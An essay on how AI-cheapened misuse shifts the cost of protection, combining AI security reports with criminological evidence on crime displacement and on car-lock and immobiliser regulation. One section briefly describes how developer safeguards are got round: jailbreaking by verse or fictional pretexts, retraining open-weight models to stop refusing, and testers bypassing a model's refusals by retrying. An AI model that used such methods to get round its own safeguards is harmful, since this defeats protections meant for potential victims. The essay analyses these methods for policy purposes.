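# Who should pay for defence when AI makes misuse cheap

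## How cheap attacks raise the question of who pays for protection

Generative AI systems, which produce text, computer code, pictures or speech on request, are general-purpose tools, and criminals use them much as everyone else does. With such a system, a person can write a plausible letter in a language they do not speak, copy a stranger's voice, look for flaws in software or make a sexual picture of a classmate. Skilled and patient offenders could already do most of this, but it now takes less skill and patience, so people and institutions that once needed little protection begin to need more. This raises the question of who should supply that protection and who should pay for it. The candidates include the people under threat, their banks and software suppliers, the state, and the companies that develop AI. Criminologists, lawyers and economists studied how to divide such costs long before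 generative AI existed.

### The barrier to misuse

The barrier to misuse is the skill, money, time and access that a person needs before they can do a given harm. Take spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker studies one person and then writes to them in the guise of a colleague or friend. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a competent fraudster spends a day on each target, that the day is worth $300, and that one attempt in twenty succeeds. An attempt is worth making only if

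p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success brings in, and c is the cost of trying. With p at 0.05 and c at $300, V has to be more than $6,000. The accounts department of a large manufacturer clears that easily. A dental practice, where the receptionist can move perhaps $2,000, does not. Now let a language model do the research and the writing for $1. The threshold drops to $20, and the dental practice is worth attacking, as is nearly everybody else.

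The practice had been safe without paying for protection because the labour cost of an attack kept attackers away. AI lowers that cost. It also enlarges the pool of attackers, since someone who could never have written a convincing business letter can now send one. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted both effects in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and expected existing attackers to strike more often. They also expected a trade-off to weaken. Fraudsters used to choose between sending crude messages to millions of people and careful messages to a few, but automation makes careful messages to millions affordable.

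The makers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes before the corrected version reaches users, so anyone can study a fix and try to work out the flaw behind it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Many people who could never have written a browser attack have $1,000. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the files and anyone can run and alter it.

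AI lowers some barriers to misuse more than others. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, recalls an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from the open literature alone. Obtaining the nuclear material would have been much harder, and a chatbot that explains physics does little to help with that. For chemical and biological weapons, many of the starting materials are easy to get but the laboratory technique is difficult, so advice on technique might matter more. Once knowledge is easy to get, the remaining barrier is often a gatekeeper, a third party that can block an attack. Examples include a bank that holds back a suspicious transfer and a company that refuses to make a dangerous stretch of DNA.

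### From a model to a harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the route from an AI system to the damage it does into five steps. In their running example a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, gets into a company's systems, and sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state, which copies the weapon or learns its weak points. Different parties can step in at different places:

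| Step | In the example | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes persuasive messages | Developer, state | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available | Developer, state | Release it in stages, or only through a service the developer can monitor |
| Use | The criminal writes to the staff | Gatekeeper, possible victim, state | Keep staff contact details out of reach; make punishment credible |
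| First harm | The criminal gets into the files | Possible victim, software supplier | Warn staff of suspect emails; let very few people open sensitive files |
| Wider impact | A foreign state exploits the secrets | Victim, state | Plant false documents among the real ones; discourage experts from working for the buyer |

Measures at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues call all later measures adaptation, which means reducing the harm AI does while taking its abilities and their spread as given. They divide adaptation into avoidance (fewer harmful uses), defence (fewer uses that succeed) and remedy (less damage from those that do). Other authors prefer the word resilience, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a society's capacity to take a shock, adjust to it and recover.

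Much adaptation is hardening, which means making a possible target harder to attack or less rewarding, whoever pays for it. In the inequality above, hardening raises c or lowers p or V. For example, requiring two people to approve each payment lowers p. Planting false documents among the real ones lowers V, because a thief can no longer be sure what the stolen documents are worth.

Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, where governments distinguish between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway. They cite an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 27% of climate finance goes to adjustment. Though they do not pursue this point, the comparison is useful because the people who need a sea wall are often not those who burned the coal, and the engineering case for the wall does not settle who should pay for it.

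### The case for acting late in the chain

The argument for moving effort downstream, towards the later steps, begins with the weakness of developer-side safeguards, the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse of its own model, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Users get round refusals by rewording their requests, which is called jailbreaking. Rescorla cites researchers who did this by writing the request in verse, and others who obtained a phishing email by pretending to need it for a novel. Users of an open-weight model can also run it without the developer's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. Bernardi and colleagues add that models can be leaked or stolen, and that some developers choose to publish them without safeguards. Safeguards caused Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) little trouble in its tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading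 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

Rescorla concludes that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and that policy should therefore concentrate on the downstream effects. But cheap AI matters largely because it helps unsophisticated users, and Rescorla grants that safeguards on models hosted by their developers are modestly effective. A refusal that stops a bored teenager still prevents some misuse, even if it doesn't stop an organised gang. This benefit is limited because a model's safeguards only need to be removed once. Uncensored versions of popular open-weight models already circulate widely, so the teenager can download one without knowing how to remove the safeguards.

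How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are, and they follow the best closed ones within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that the first public closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, on a general index of ability came 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days. The lag seems to be longer in hacking. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives that figure for October, while AISI found four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten for models released through most of 2025. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at offensive hacking, was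 still well behind the American leaders, although its safeguards blocked none of the attack work.

Models that follow the leading ones are also cheaper to run. AISI tested models in a simulated break-in on a company network and estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek's model did worse. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these estimates apply to weakly defended targets, which include most small organisations.

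Once a developer has released a model's files, nobody can recall them. Keeping a model closed therefore delays misuse, and AISI describes the delay as a period in which defenders can prepare. Some defenders benefit a lot from this. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used early access to a powerful Anthropic model to find flaws in its browser. A dental practice has no such access and probably does not know that it has this time to prepare. The value of the delay depends on somebody using it to pay for the protection of people who will not pay for it themselves.

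One objection to restrictions is that they block good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues give virology as an example: a model that lacks information about dangerous viruses is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist trying to fight disease. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, make the same objection in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The example suits their argument because encryption mainly protects people, whereas a tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever acts on the results first. Rescorla thinks that for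 now this favours attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan use these points to argue against what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most hands. Nuclear nonproliferation worked, to the extent it did, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they see no comparable physical bottleneck in AI. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to strengthen schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are poorly defended now. They want AI-assisted security testing for them, rewards for reporting flaws in products made outside the technology industry, and better screening of DNA orders. They also see it as an advantage that "resilience does not impose costs on AI companies".

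### Where defence happens and who pays for it

If every premise is right, defence often works best close to the target, but that doesn't settle who should pay for it. A hospital that replaces its old computers is doing downstream work whether the money comes from its own budget, taxpayers, a levy on AI developers or damages that a court orders a developer to pay. Similarly, a government could pay a developer to monitor its users more closely. If AI companies pay nothing towards resilience, that is because someone has chosen to fund it without them.

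Kapoor and Narayanan call for public investment, which means taxpayers would pay, though they admit that the US government is bad at the patient legislating, funding and coordinating this would take. Their reason for sparing the companies is less clear. Early in the essay they object that restrictions burden firms that are not directly responsible for the harm, but later they describe restrictions as "morally satisfying" because the burden lands on "the companies that create these risks". Both descriptions can be true, since a firm can create a risk without committing the crime that follows. They leave open whether such a firm owes anything towards the defence.

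The two questions are related because charging people changes what they do. A developer that pays for harm done with its models has a reason to release them more carefully, and a hospital that can pass its losses on to others has less reason to fix its computers. The most capable open-weight models also come from Chinese laboratories, and a government that cannot stop its residents from running them may find it just as hard to collect money from their developers. The premise about open weights is therefore some reason not to charge developers, but it has no bearing on whether a dental practice should pay instead.

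### Four meanings of burden

When people complain that the burden of AI misuse falls on its victims, they may mean that victims have to do the protective work, pay for it, bear the loss when it fails, or take the blame. In a single incident, each of these can fall on a different party. Suppose a criminal clones a dentist's voice and phones the receptionist, who sends $2,000 to a stranger. The contractor who set up the practice's payment rules did the protective work, and the practice paid for it. The bank bears the loss because it refunds the money, and the receptionist gets the blame.

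A policy can shift the losses from fraud, the expense of protection or the work of protection without shifting the others. If banks must refund fraudulent payments, the practice no longer bears the loss, but its receptionist must still decide whether a call from a familiar voice is genuine. A grant for security software changes who pays, but someone at the practice still has to install it. Some policies shift more than one of these. A bank that bears the losses has a reason to start looking for suspicious transfers, and it may recover the expense from all its customers through higher fees.

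Left to themselves, the parties will often protect too little, because some costs and benefits fall on people other than the one who decides (externalities). Brundage and colleagues mention internet-connected household devices, which attackers take over in large numbers and use to knock websites offline. The owner of a hijacked camera may notice nothing and has little reason to pay for a safer one, and the website's owner cannot fix other people's cameras. Protecting one target can also affect its neighbours, because the attacker may turn to them instead (displacement) or be put off attacking them as well (diffusion of benefits).

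"Cheapest cost avoider" is a term lawyers and economists use for the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 dental practices could each buy a filter against fraudulent email for $500 a year, or $5 million in all, while their common email provider could filter everyone's messages for $200,000. The provider is the cheapest cost avoider, so it would be wasteful for anyone else to do the filtering. But the practices could still pay for it, at $20 each, and the provider may be blameless. Any claim about who ought to pay therefore needs a further argument.

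The email filter in this example is a built-in protection, which comes with a product by default and requires no action from the user. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues already thought that most potential victims would depend on such protection. They expected governments and large corporations, which had the most to lose, to protect themselves. Small firms, individuals, poorer states and companies slow to adopt new technology would be unprotected unless defences were cheap or "baked into widespread technology". Regulators might have to require this. Large technology companies might offer built-in protection unprompted, as they had with spam filters, but that would tie customers to them and give them still more data and power. Non-profit organisations might also give it away.

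Eight years later, Rescorla finds that much of the software other products depend on, such as the operating system Linux and the encryption library OpenSSL, has no large vendor behind it, and that many critical projects of this kind have too little money to put security first. Rescorla wants governments to help pay for the work. A dental practice could not afford to have a flaw in OpenSSL repaired, and it probably doesn't know who could repair it.

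## How to tell whether crime fell or moved

If one dental practice's email filter only sends the fraudster to the practice next door, the number of frauds stays the same. This matters for who should pay, because a measure that prevents crime benefits the whole town, while one that only moves crime helps its buyer and harms the neighbours. Criminologists have argued since the 1970s about whether crime falls or moves, mostly in studies of burglary, robbery and drug dealing, and they have developed ways to tell which has happened.

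### The objection that offenders go elsewhere

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the opportunities for it, not the people who commit it. Examples include door locks, street lights, cameras, gates across back alleys and most hardening. The theory is that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, even if only briefly and with poor information, so changing any of these can deter them.

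Critics reply that such measures don't address the causes of crime. If poverty, addiction or upbringing drives someone to steal, a locked door only sends them to another house, and the total number of thefts stays the same. Criminologists call this the hydraulic view of crime. If this view is right, locks protect the people who have them by shifting thefts onto the people who don't.

The criminologist Nick Tilley asks whether crime would rise if every existing security measure disappeared. Hardly anyone would say no, so the existing measures must be preventing some crime. This is a good argument against the extreme version of the hydraulic view, which holds that blocked crime always moves elsewhere. But it compares security for everyone with security for no one, and usually some people have locks and others do not.

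Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a book published in 1984, and only 43% said they would look for another target when something stopped them. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes guides for police, thinks whether crime moves depends on how motivated the offender is, which other places and methods they know, and whether suitable targets are within reach. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. Career criminals, and people who steal to pay for drugs, are more likely to keep going.

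Even determined offenders may have no convenient place to move to. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner* (2026), a reprint of a 2006 study by David Weisburd and colleagues, is about police action against drug dealing and prostitution. Some of the offenders the researchers interviewed said they would not move because other offenders controlled the alternative areas.

### Kinds of displacement, and the opposite effect

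Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for the US Justice Department, lists five ways crime can move when an opportunity is blocked. Offenders can change the place, time, target, method or type of offence. Some criminologists add a sixth, in which new people take over the offending. Most of the examples below come from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, which reviewed studies published up to March 2021.

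| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Police patrol one street, and offenders move to another close by |
| Time | Offenders see that a foot patrol is temporary and wait for it to end |
| Target | Householders mark their property, and burglaries of businesses increase |
| Method | Gates close the alley behind a row of houses, and burglars come in at the front |
| Offence | Residents install devices against burglary, and robberies and thefts of vehicles and bicycles increase |
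| Offender | The port of Rotterdam tightens its security, and port employees begin to help cocaine traffickers |

Guerette excludes the last kind, calling it replacement, because the original offenders have not changed what they do. This distinction hardly matters for the port, where employees could pass on access cards or get round the checks. Traffickers with inside help therefore faced less of the new security than outsiders did.

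Displaced crime can also be less or more harmful than the crime it replaces. Guerette calls displacement benign if, for example, robbers turn to petty theft or offences against the same few victims spread over many, and malign if the new offences are more serious or fall on more vulnerable people. A scheme could therefore reduce the number of crimes and still do harm if it moved the remaining ones from wealthy households to elderly people living alone.

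Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement. After a burglary scheme in Liverpool, burglary fell in the homes the scheme had secured and in nearby homes it had not. One explanation is that offenders seldom know where a scheme ends, so they overestimate its reach and avoid the surrounding streets. Another is that they give up because finding an unprotected house is now more trouble than the burglary is worth. Diffusion and displacement can happen together. If half the homes in a neighbourhood get new locks, burglars might stop breaking into any home there and steal cars instead.

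### The weighted displacement quotient

To find out what happened, an evaluator needs crime counts from three areas, before and after the scheme. Area A is the protected one. Area B is nearby, where displaced crime would probably turn up. Area C is a control, similar to the others but out of the scheme's reach, and it gives an idea of what would have happened anyway. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined the counts into one number, the weighted displacement quotient:

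WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Here 0 means before the scheme and 1 means after it. The first bracket measures how much crime changed in the nearby area compared with the control, and the second does the same for the protected area.

Suppose that burglaries in A fall from 100 to 70, those in B rise from 100 to 105, and those in C stay at 1,000. The first bracket is 0.105 − 0.100, or 0.005. The second is 0.070 − 0.100, or −0.030. Dividing the first by the second gives about −0.17, so for every six burglaries prevented in A, there was one extra in B. The scheme prevented 30 burglaries in A and moved 5 to B, a net reduction of 25.

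A quotient between 0 and −1 means some crime moved but the scheme still reduced crime overall. At −1 the displacement cancels the gain, and below −1 the two areas together have more crime than they would have had without the scheme. A positive quotient means the nearby area also benefited, which is called diffusion, and a quotient above 1 means it benefited more than the protected area.

The trend in the control area can change the result substantially. Suppose A and B have the same counts as before, but burglary in C falls from 1,000 to 900 because it is falling everywhere. Without the scheme, A and B would then have had about 90 burglaries each. The scheme prevented only 20 in A, and B had 15 more than expected. The quotient is now −0.75, so three quarters of the apparent reduction in A moved to B.

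If crime rises in both A and B, both brackets are positive and so is the quotient, which then looks like diffusion even though crime fell in neither area. Bowers and Johnson therefore hold that a scheme can have displaced crime only if crime fell in the area it was meant to protect.

Guerette describes a case from Lancashire in England, where police and others improved lighting and fencing in a poor neighbourhood of mostly rented homes, enforced the law more strictly and ran youth programmes. Recorded crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. Guerette reports a quotient of 0.411, but these counts give 0.26. Both values indicate diffusion, meaning that the benefit spread to the surrounding area. Guerette's estimate that about 131 crimes were prevented in total does follow from the counts, and roughly 27 of those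 were in the surrounding area.

A quotient doesn't include a margin of error. In an area that normally has about 100 burglaries a year, the number can easily vary by ten from year to year by chance, so the five extra burglaries in the invented example might mean nothing. They might just be noticeable if area B normally has 100 burglaries, but not if it is large enough to have 5,000.

### What the reviews found

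The most widely cited review is by Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They went through 102 evaluations of situational schemes and concluded that displacement is the exception rather than the rule. Many of the evaluations looked in several areas or for several kinds of displacement, so the 102 evaluations yielded 574 observations. In his guide, Guerette reports that displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. He also gives the figures for each kind (which add up to 572 observations, not 574):

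| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place, which made up almost half of the observations. Across the other four kinds, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. The familiar summary that crime is as likely to fall nearby as to move there is therefore true of neighbouring streets but not of other targets or methods. There were few observations, though, especially for time.

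Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the rise in crime nearby with the fall in the protected area. When crime did move nearby, the rise tended to be smaller than the fall, so the schemes were still worthwhile on average. This comparison is better evidence than the percentages because it measures amounts of crime, but it covers only displacement from place to place.

Police operations have had similar results. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies of patrols, crackdowns and other police work aimed at particular areas. Sixteen had the counts needed for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. The results are odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that crime fell compared with the control area. Because some studies allowed several comparisons,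 the review calculated a best and a worst case. In the targeted areas, the ratio was 1.39 in the best case and 1.15 in the worst. In the surrounding areas, it was 1.14 and 1.04, though the 1.04 could easily be due to chance.

The official summary of the review calls diffusion the more likely result. That slightly overstates the evidence, since the average change in the surrounding areas was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of general displacement. The review also found that nearly all of the 44 studies had looked for displacement, while about half had not examined diffusion.

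Studies of small areas might miss crime that moves across town. Criminologists pooled 20 studies of schemes covering medium-sized or large areas and found no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

CREST reports that 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement found some (55%), and 30 of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion found it (91%). The 55% is higher than Guerette and Bowers's 26% partly because CREST counts studies, not observations, so a study that looks in five places and finds displacement in one counts as having found it. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but these percentages only weakly support that. Researchers may be more inclined to report on diffusion when they have already noticed it, and more studies found displacement than diffusion.

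More recent studies can track crime by street and by hour. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable*, used records from Fortaleza, a violent city in north-eastern Brazil. The highway police set up 3,423 roadblocks there in 2012 and 2013, at places and times that drivers could not predict. Officers typically stopped about 96 vehicles over five and a half hours. Roadblocks reduced violent crime in the immediate area by 35%. Crime rose by 6% just after the police left, but the roadblocks still deterred crime two or three days later, which cancelled out the rise. Carvalho and Guerra found no displacement to blocks within 1.5 kilometres.

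They also calculated that the police spent $3.2 million on the roadblocks over two years, while the reduction in crime was worth $2.3 million, so the roadblocks were not worth the money on crime alone. But the roadblocks also brought in $7.4 million in traffic fines, so in effect people with expired licences and broken tail lights paid for everyone's protection against robbery.

Carvalho and Guerra describe less encouraging results from an experiment on 1,919 street segments in Bogotá, Colombia. Over eight months the city gave some segments more police patrols, some more services such as street-light repairs and rubbish collection, some both and some neither. The extra patrols had almost no effect on crime where they took place, yet about 872 crimes moved to nearby streets. Under Bowers and Johnson's rule, crime has to fall in the protected area first, so this hardly counts as displacement,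 but people in the nearby streets were still worse off.

### From burglars to online offenders

People who want to apply these findings to AI misuse often start from the 26% figure. It is the share of observations that showed displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that moved elsewhere. A scheme that prevents 100 burglaries and moves 90 of them counts as one observation of displacement, and so does a scheme that moves two. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats the figure as a general guide only, because reviewers counted anything "consistent with" displacement and many of the studies had weak designs.

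Distance is a larger problem. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network, points out that displacement requires offenders who can change their place, time and method. A burglar whose usual streets have new locks must travel to another area and learn its layout, and many burglars lack the determination. A fraudster who sends emails doesn't have to travel, and if one dental practice blocks the message, he can email the next one on his list. The reassuring results about place are therefore the least relevant to online crime. The figures for target and method, where displacement was more common than diffusion, are more relevant, but those figures rest on 80 and 49 observations, nearly all of them presumably about ordinary crime.

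Whether crime moves also depends on the offender's motive. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects people who offend for money to look for other targets with similar rewards, while people who act out of emotion are less likely to switch. On that basis, fraud should move more readily than abuse directed at one person, because a fraudster doesn't care which practice pays, while a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate gains little from a picture of somebody else.

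Much of the evidence also comes from policing, and police patrols work differently from email filters. People can see an officer in the street but can't be sure where the officer will go next, and much of the diffusion around patrols may come from this uncertainty. An online offender can often find out which targets have protection by trying them, at little risk of arrest, and so has less reason to avoid the unprotected ones.

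Most evaluations end within two years, and most look only at nearby areas. Offenders may need longer to adapt. When gates closed off back alleys, burglars did not switch to front doors straight away. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may also turn to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. If some burglars did so, studies of burglary would have counted the change as a success.

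Supporters of situational prevention have answers to several of these points. A study limited to the next few streets could miss diffusion of benefits as well as displacement. Studies of larger areas found no general displacement. Even where crime does move, a partial shift leaves a net gain. Reviews have repeatedly found that blocked crime usually does not reappear elsewhere, though critics have predicted for decades that it must.

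They can also say that mobility depends on more than travel. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders keep to targets and methods they know, and that most opportunists will not bother to learn new ones. A fraudster may understand one bank's procedures, write in one language and have accomplices in one country who can withdraw the money. Moving to another bank or country would take work, even without travel. This is probably the best answer to the point about distance, although it is weaker where AI supplies the missing language or skill.

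These replies count against the claim that displacement is inevitable, online or elsewhere, but they don't show that online displacement is small, because studies of streets cannot measure it. The quotient could in principle, but it needs a nearby area and a control, and both are hard to find online. Guerette advises evaluators to choose a nearby area where displaced crime could plausibly go, to keep it in proportion to the protected area, and to make sure the control is out of the scheme's reach. For a gang that writes to dental practices, the plausible area is every other practice with an email address, and a few hundred displaced frauds would be too few to detect among so many.

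An email provider might be able to measure this better than a police force. It could switch on a new filter for a random half of the dental practices it serves in one country, and count the frauds against both halves before and after. The other half would be area B, where fraud might move. Area C would have to be practices that the same fraudsters could not easily turn to. Practices in a country with another language might have served until recently, but fraudsters can now use a language model to write to those too.

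## Car locks, immobilisers and hidden trackers

Car theft is easier to study than online fraud. Insurers require owners to report a stolen car, so police figures are fairly complete, and registers show how many cars of each age are on the road. Governments have also made manufacturers build in new security devices from a fixed date, so researchers can compare products made before and after that date. The buyer of the new car or house usually paid for the device, and thieves could target people with older cars or houses instead.

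### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

A steering lock stops the wheel from turning once the driver has removed the key. From July 1961 West Germany required an anti-theft device on new cars and on new motorcycles capable of at least 25 km/h, and owners of existing vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to fit one. Manufacturers chose steering locks for the new vehicles. In Britain, under an agreement between manufacturers and the Home Office, the interior ministry, every new car had a steering lock from January 1971, at a cost of about £10 per car. Owners of older cars did not have to fit one.

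*Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) compared car thefts in London in 1969, before the locks, and in 1973, using up to 40 recent thefts from each of the city's 23 main police divisions in each year. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the stolen cars in 1969 but only 5.1% in 1973, when all cars of that age had a lock. A newer car's risk of theft fell by about two thirds, while an older car's risk nearly doubled. Among commercial vehicles and motorcycles, which had no comparable protection, the newer ones' share of thefts rose slightly, so the fall for newer cars was not simply due to thieves losing interest in new vehicles.

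Mayhew and colleagues thought that part of the increased risk to older cars was displacement, but their figures are not enough to work out how much. The figures imply that thefts per car rose by about half overall. If they would have risen by that much without the locks, then nearly all the thefts the locks prevented moved to older cars. If they would have nearly doubled, no thefts moved, and the locks spared newer cars the increase. Other recorded crime in London rose by 22% between 1970 and 1974, so a near-doubling of car theft would have been surprising, and some displacement seems likely.

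Mayhew and colleagues expected the problem to shrink as people scrapped their old cars. In 1973 thieves took one in 32 of London's unprotected cars. To take the same number in 1980, when about 81% of cars would have locks, they would have to take one in 13. The researchers thought this implausible, particularly for joyriders and people who took a car to get home after missing the last bus.

Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, reports that the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales did not fall in the 1970s, but rose only from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles during the 1980s, while the rate of theft from vehicles doubled. The proportion of stolen vehicles never recovered also grew, which suggests that casual theft had become less common than theft for profit or insurance fraud. Webb takes this as evidence that the locks helped. Some thieves may have switched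 to stealing radios, though Webb notes that manufacturers were putting better ones in ordinary cars and that victims had begun to report more of these thefts.

Webb finds that thefts of all motor vehicles in West Germany fell by 20% between 1960 and 1963, but that the change for cars alone is unknown because separate figures begin only in 1963. Mayhew and colleagues had mistakenly reported a 62% fall in car theft over the same period, by comparing a police figure that included motorcycles with a later one that did not. From 1963 until the 1980s, the rate of theft for vehicles with four or more wheels kept falling.

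Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles rose sharply. By 1980 they made up 70% of German vehicle thefts, compared with 11% at most in Britain and America. Thieves may have switched from cars to two-wheelers, since the rule exempted the slowest mopeds. The locks may also have worked badly on two-wheelers, because handlebars give a thief more leverage than a steering wheel and a light moped can be lifted off the ground. Theft of two-wheelers fell steeply in the 1980s after Germany began to require helmets, because a thief without one was easy to spot. Car theft did not rise again in response. Webb thinks that protecting every car within a year may have ended young people's habit of stealing cars, so that they no longer knew how to do it when mopeds became harder to steal.

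The German approach cost more initially. Mayhew and colleagues assumed that fitting a lock cost £15 for an existing car and £10 in the factory, and they estimated that German owners had paid about £70 for each theft prevented. That estimate relied on the mistaken figure for 1960, so the real cost was higher. In Britain only the owners of new cars paid for locks, but some thefts probably shifted from newer cars to older ones. Webb points out that older cars are more likely to belong to poorer people.

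### Engine immobilisers in the Netherlands

An immobiliser is an electronic device that blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the engine by joining wires. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. Like the British agreement, the rule did not apply to existing cars.

*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records of every car stolen between 1995 and 2008 to study thefts of 24 common models. Manufacturers made immobilisers standard at different times between 1995 and 1998. For example, a Peugeot 306 built in 1997 had one as standard, but a Renault Clio of the same age did not. The two economists could therefore separate the immobiliser's effect from those of the model, the car's age and the year. Simply comparing new and old cars would have been misleading, because thieves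 may prefer cars of a certain age whatever their security.

An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) reports that theft was 72% lower for cars with a standard immobiliser than for cars without one. Part of this gap arose because thieves turned to the unprotected cars, whose risk rose by 26%. After allowing for this shift, the fall was 46%. These percentages are inexact because the model uses the logarithm of the theft rate. A coefficient of −0.46 means a fall of 37%, since e^−0.46 is about 0.63, and +0.26 means a rise of 30%. The published version gives a fall of 40% after allowing for the shift.

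More seriously, the 2013 paper presents the 46% as the fall in total car theft, but in the model it is the fall for protected cars. The effect on total theft depends on how many cars have the device. Suppose half of them do, and all cars were equally at risk before. A 37% fall in thefts of protected cars and a 30% rise in thefts of the others would reduce total theft by only about 4%. With 90% of cars protected, roughly the Dutch level by 2010, the reduction is 30%. The estimated rise for older cars without the device is imprecise, and the true increase may have been close to zero, in which case the rule reduced total theft much sooner. But if the estimate is right, most of the public benefit came only as people replaced their old cars, and until then the owners of those cars faced a higher risk of theft than before.

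The device was cheap enough for this not to matter much to the overall verdict. It cost about €50 per car. At a yearly theft risk of 0.5% and an average life of 14.5 years, a 46% reduction prevents

0.005 × 0.46 × 14.5 ≈ 0.033 thefts per car

so preventing one theft costs about €1,500. The published version has 34 cars per theft prevented, or €1,700. Even a reduction of 30% would put the cost at €2,300, and van Ours and Vollaard cite a British estimate that a vehicle theft costs society about €6,600.

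Immobilisers reduced theft of small, inexpensive cars about twice as much as theft of larger ones. For executive cars, which had the highest risk of theft, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Joyriders gave up when they could not start the engine, but professionals could steal the key from a house or a changing room, or take the car away on a lorry. After about ten years, some professionals learned to reprogram the car's electronics. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles, but they checked only whether motorcycle theft rose, and a general decline could have hidden a modest shift.

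Few people had bought this protection for themselves. In a Dutch survey in 2005, almost 90% of car owners had no security device beyond what came with the car. Van Ours and Vollaard think people neglect rare losses, and at a risk of 0.5% a year the average car would be stolen once in 200 years. Insurance may be another reason, since an insured owner saves little by preventing a theft. Making the device standard worked better than leaving the choice to owners. In the United States, which did not require immobilisers, only about a third of cars had one by 2010, and many Kia and Hyundai cars without them were later stolen.

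### Burglar-resistant doors and windows

Since January 1999, builders in the Netherlands have had to fit new homes with certified burglar-resistant doors, windows and locks. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime* (Vollaard and van Ours, 2011) tested the rule with a national crime survey from 2005 to 2008. It compared 9,784 households in homes completed from 1993 onwards, treating 2001 as the first year in which the rule applied to most completed homes. After adjusting for differences between the households, homes and neighbourhoods, it found that the rule reduced burglary by 26%, from about 1.1% of homes a year to 0.8%.

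There was no significant fall when attempted burglaries are counted as well. Burglars apparently kept trying these homes but failed to get in, which makes sense if strong window frames look much like weak ones. The rule did prevent the loss of property, though a householder with a damaged door may not feel that it prevented a crime.

Vollaard and van Ours looked for displacement among 57,422 households in older homes. If burglars had moved on to these homes, burglary there should have been more common where many of the surrounding homes were new. On average it was not, and outside the cities older homes near new ones had less burglary. One reason may be that Dutch builders put up homes in batches of about 70, so the nearest unprotected house is often some way off, whereas an unprotected car may be parked next to a protected one.

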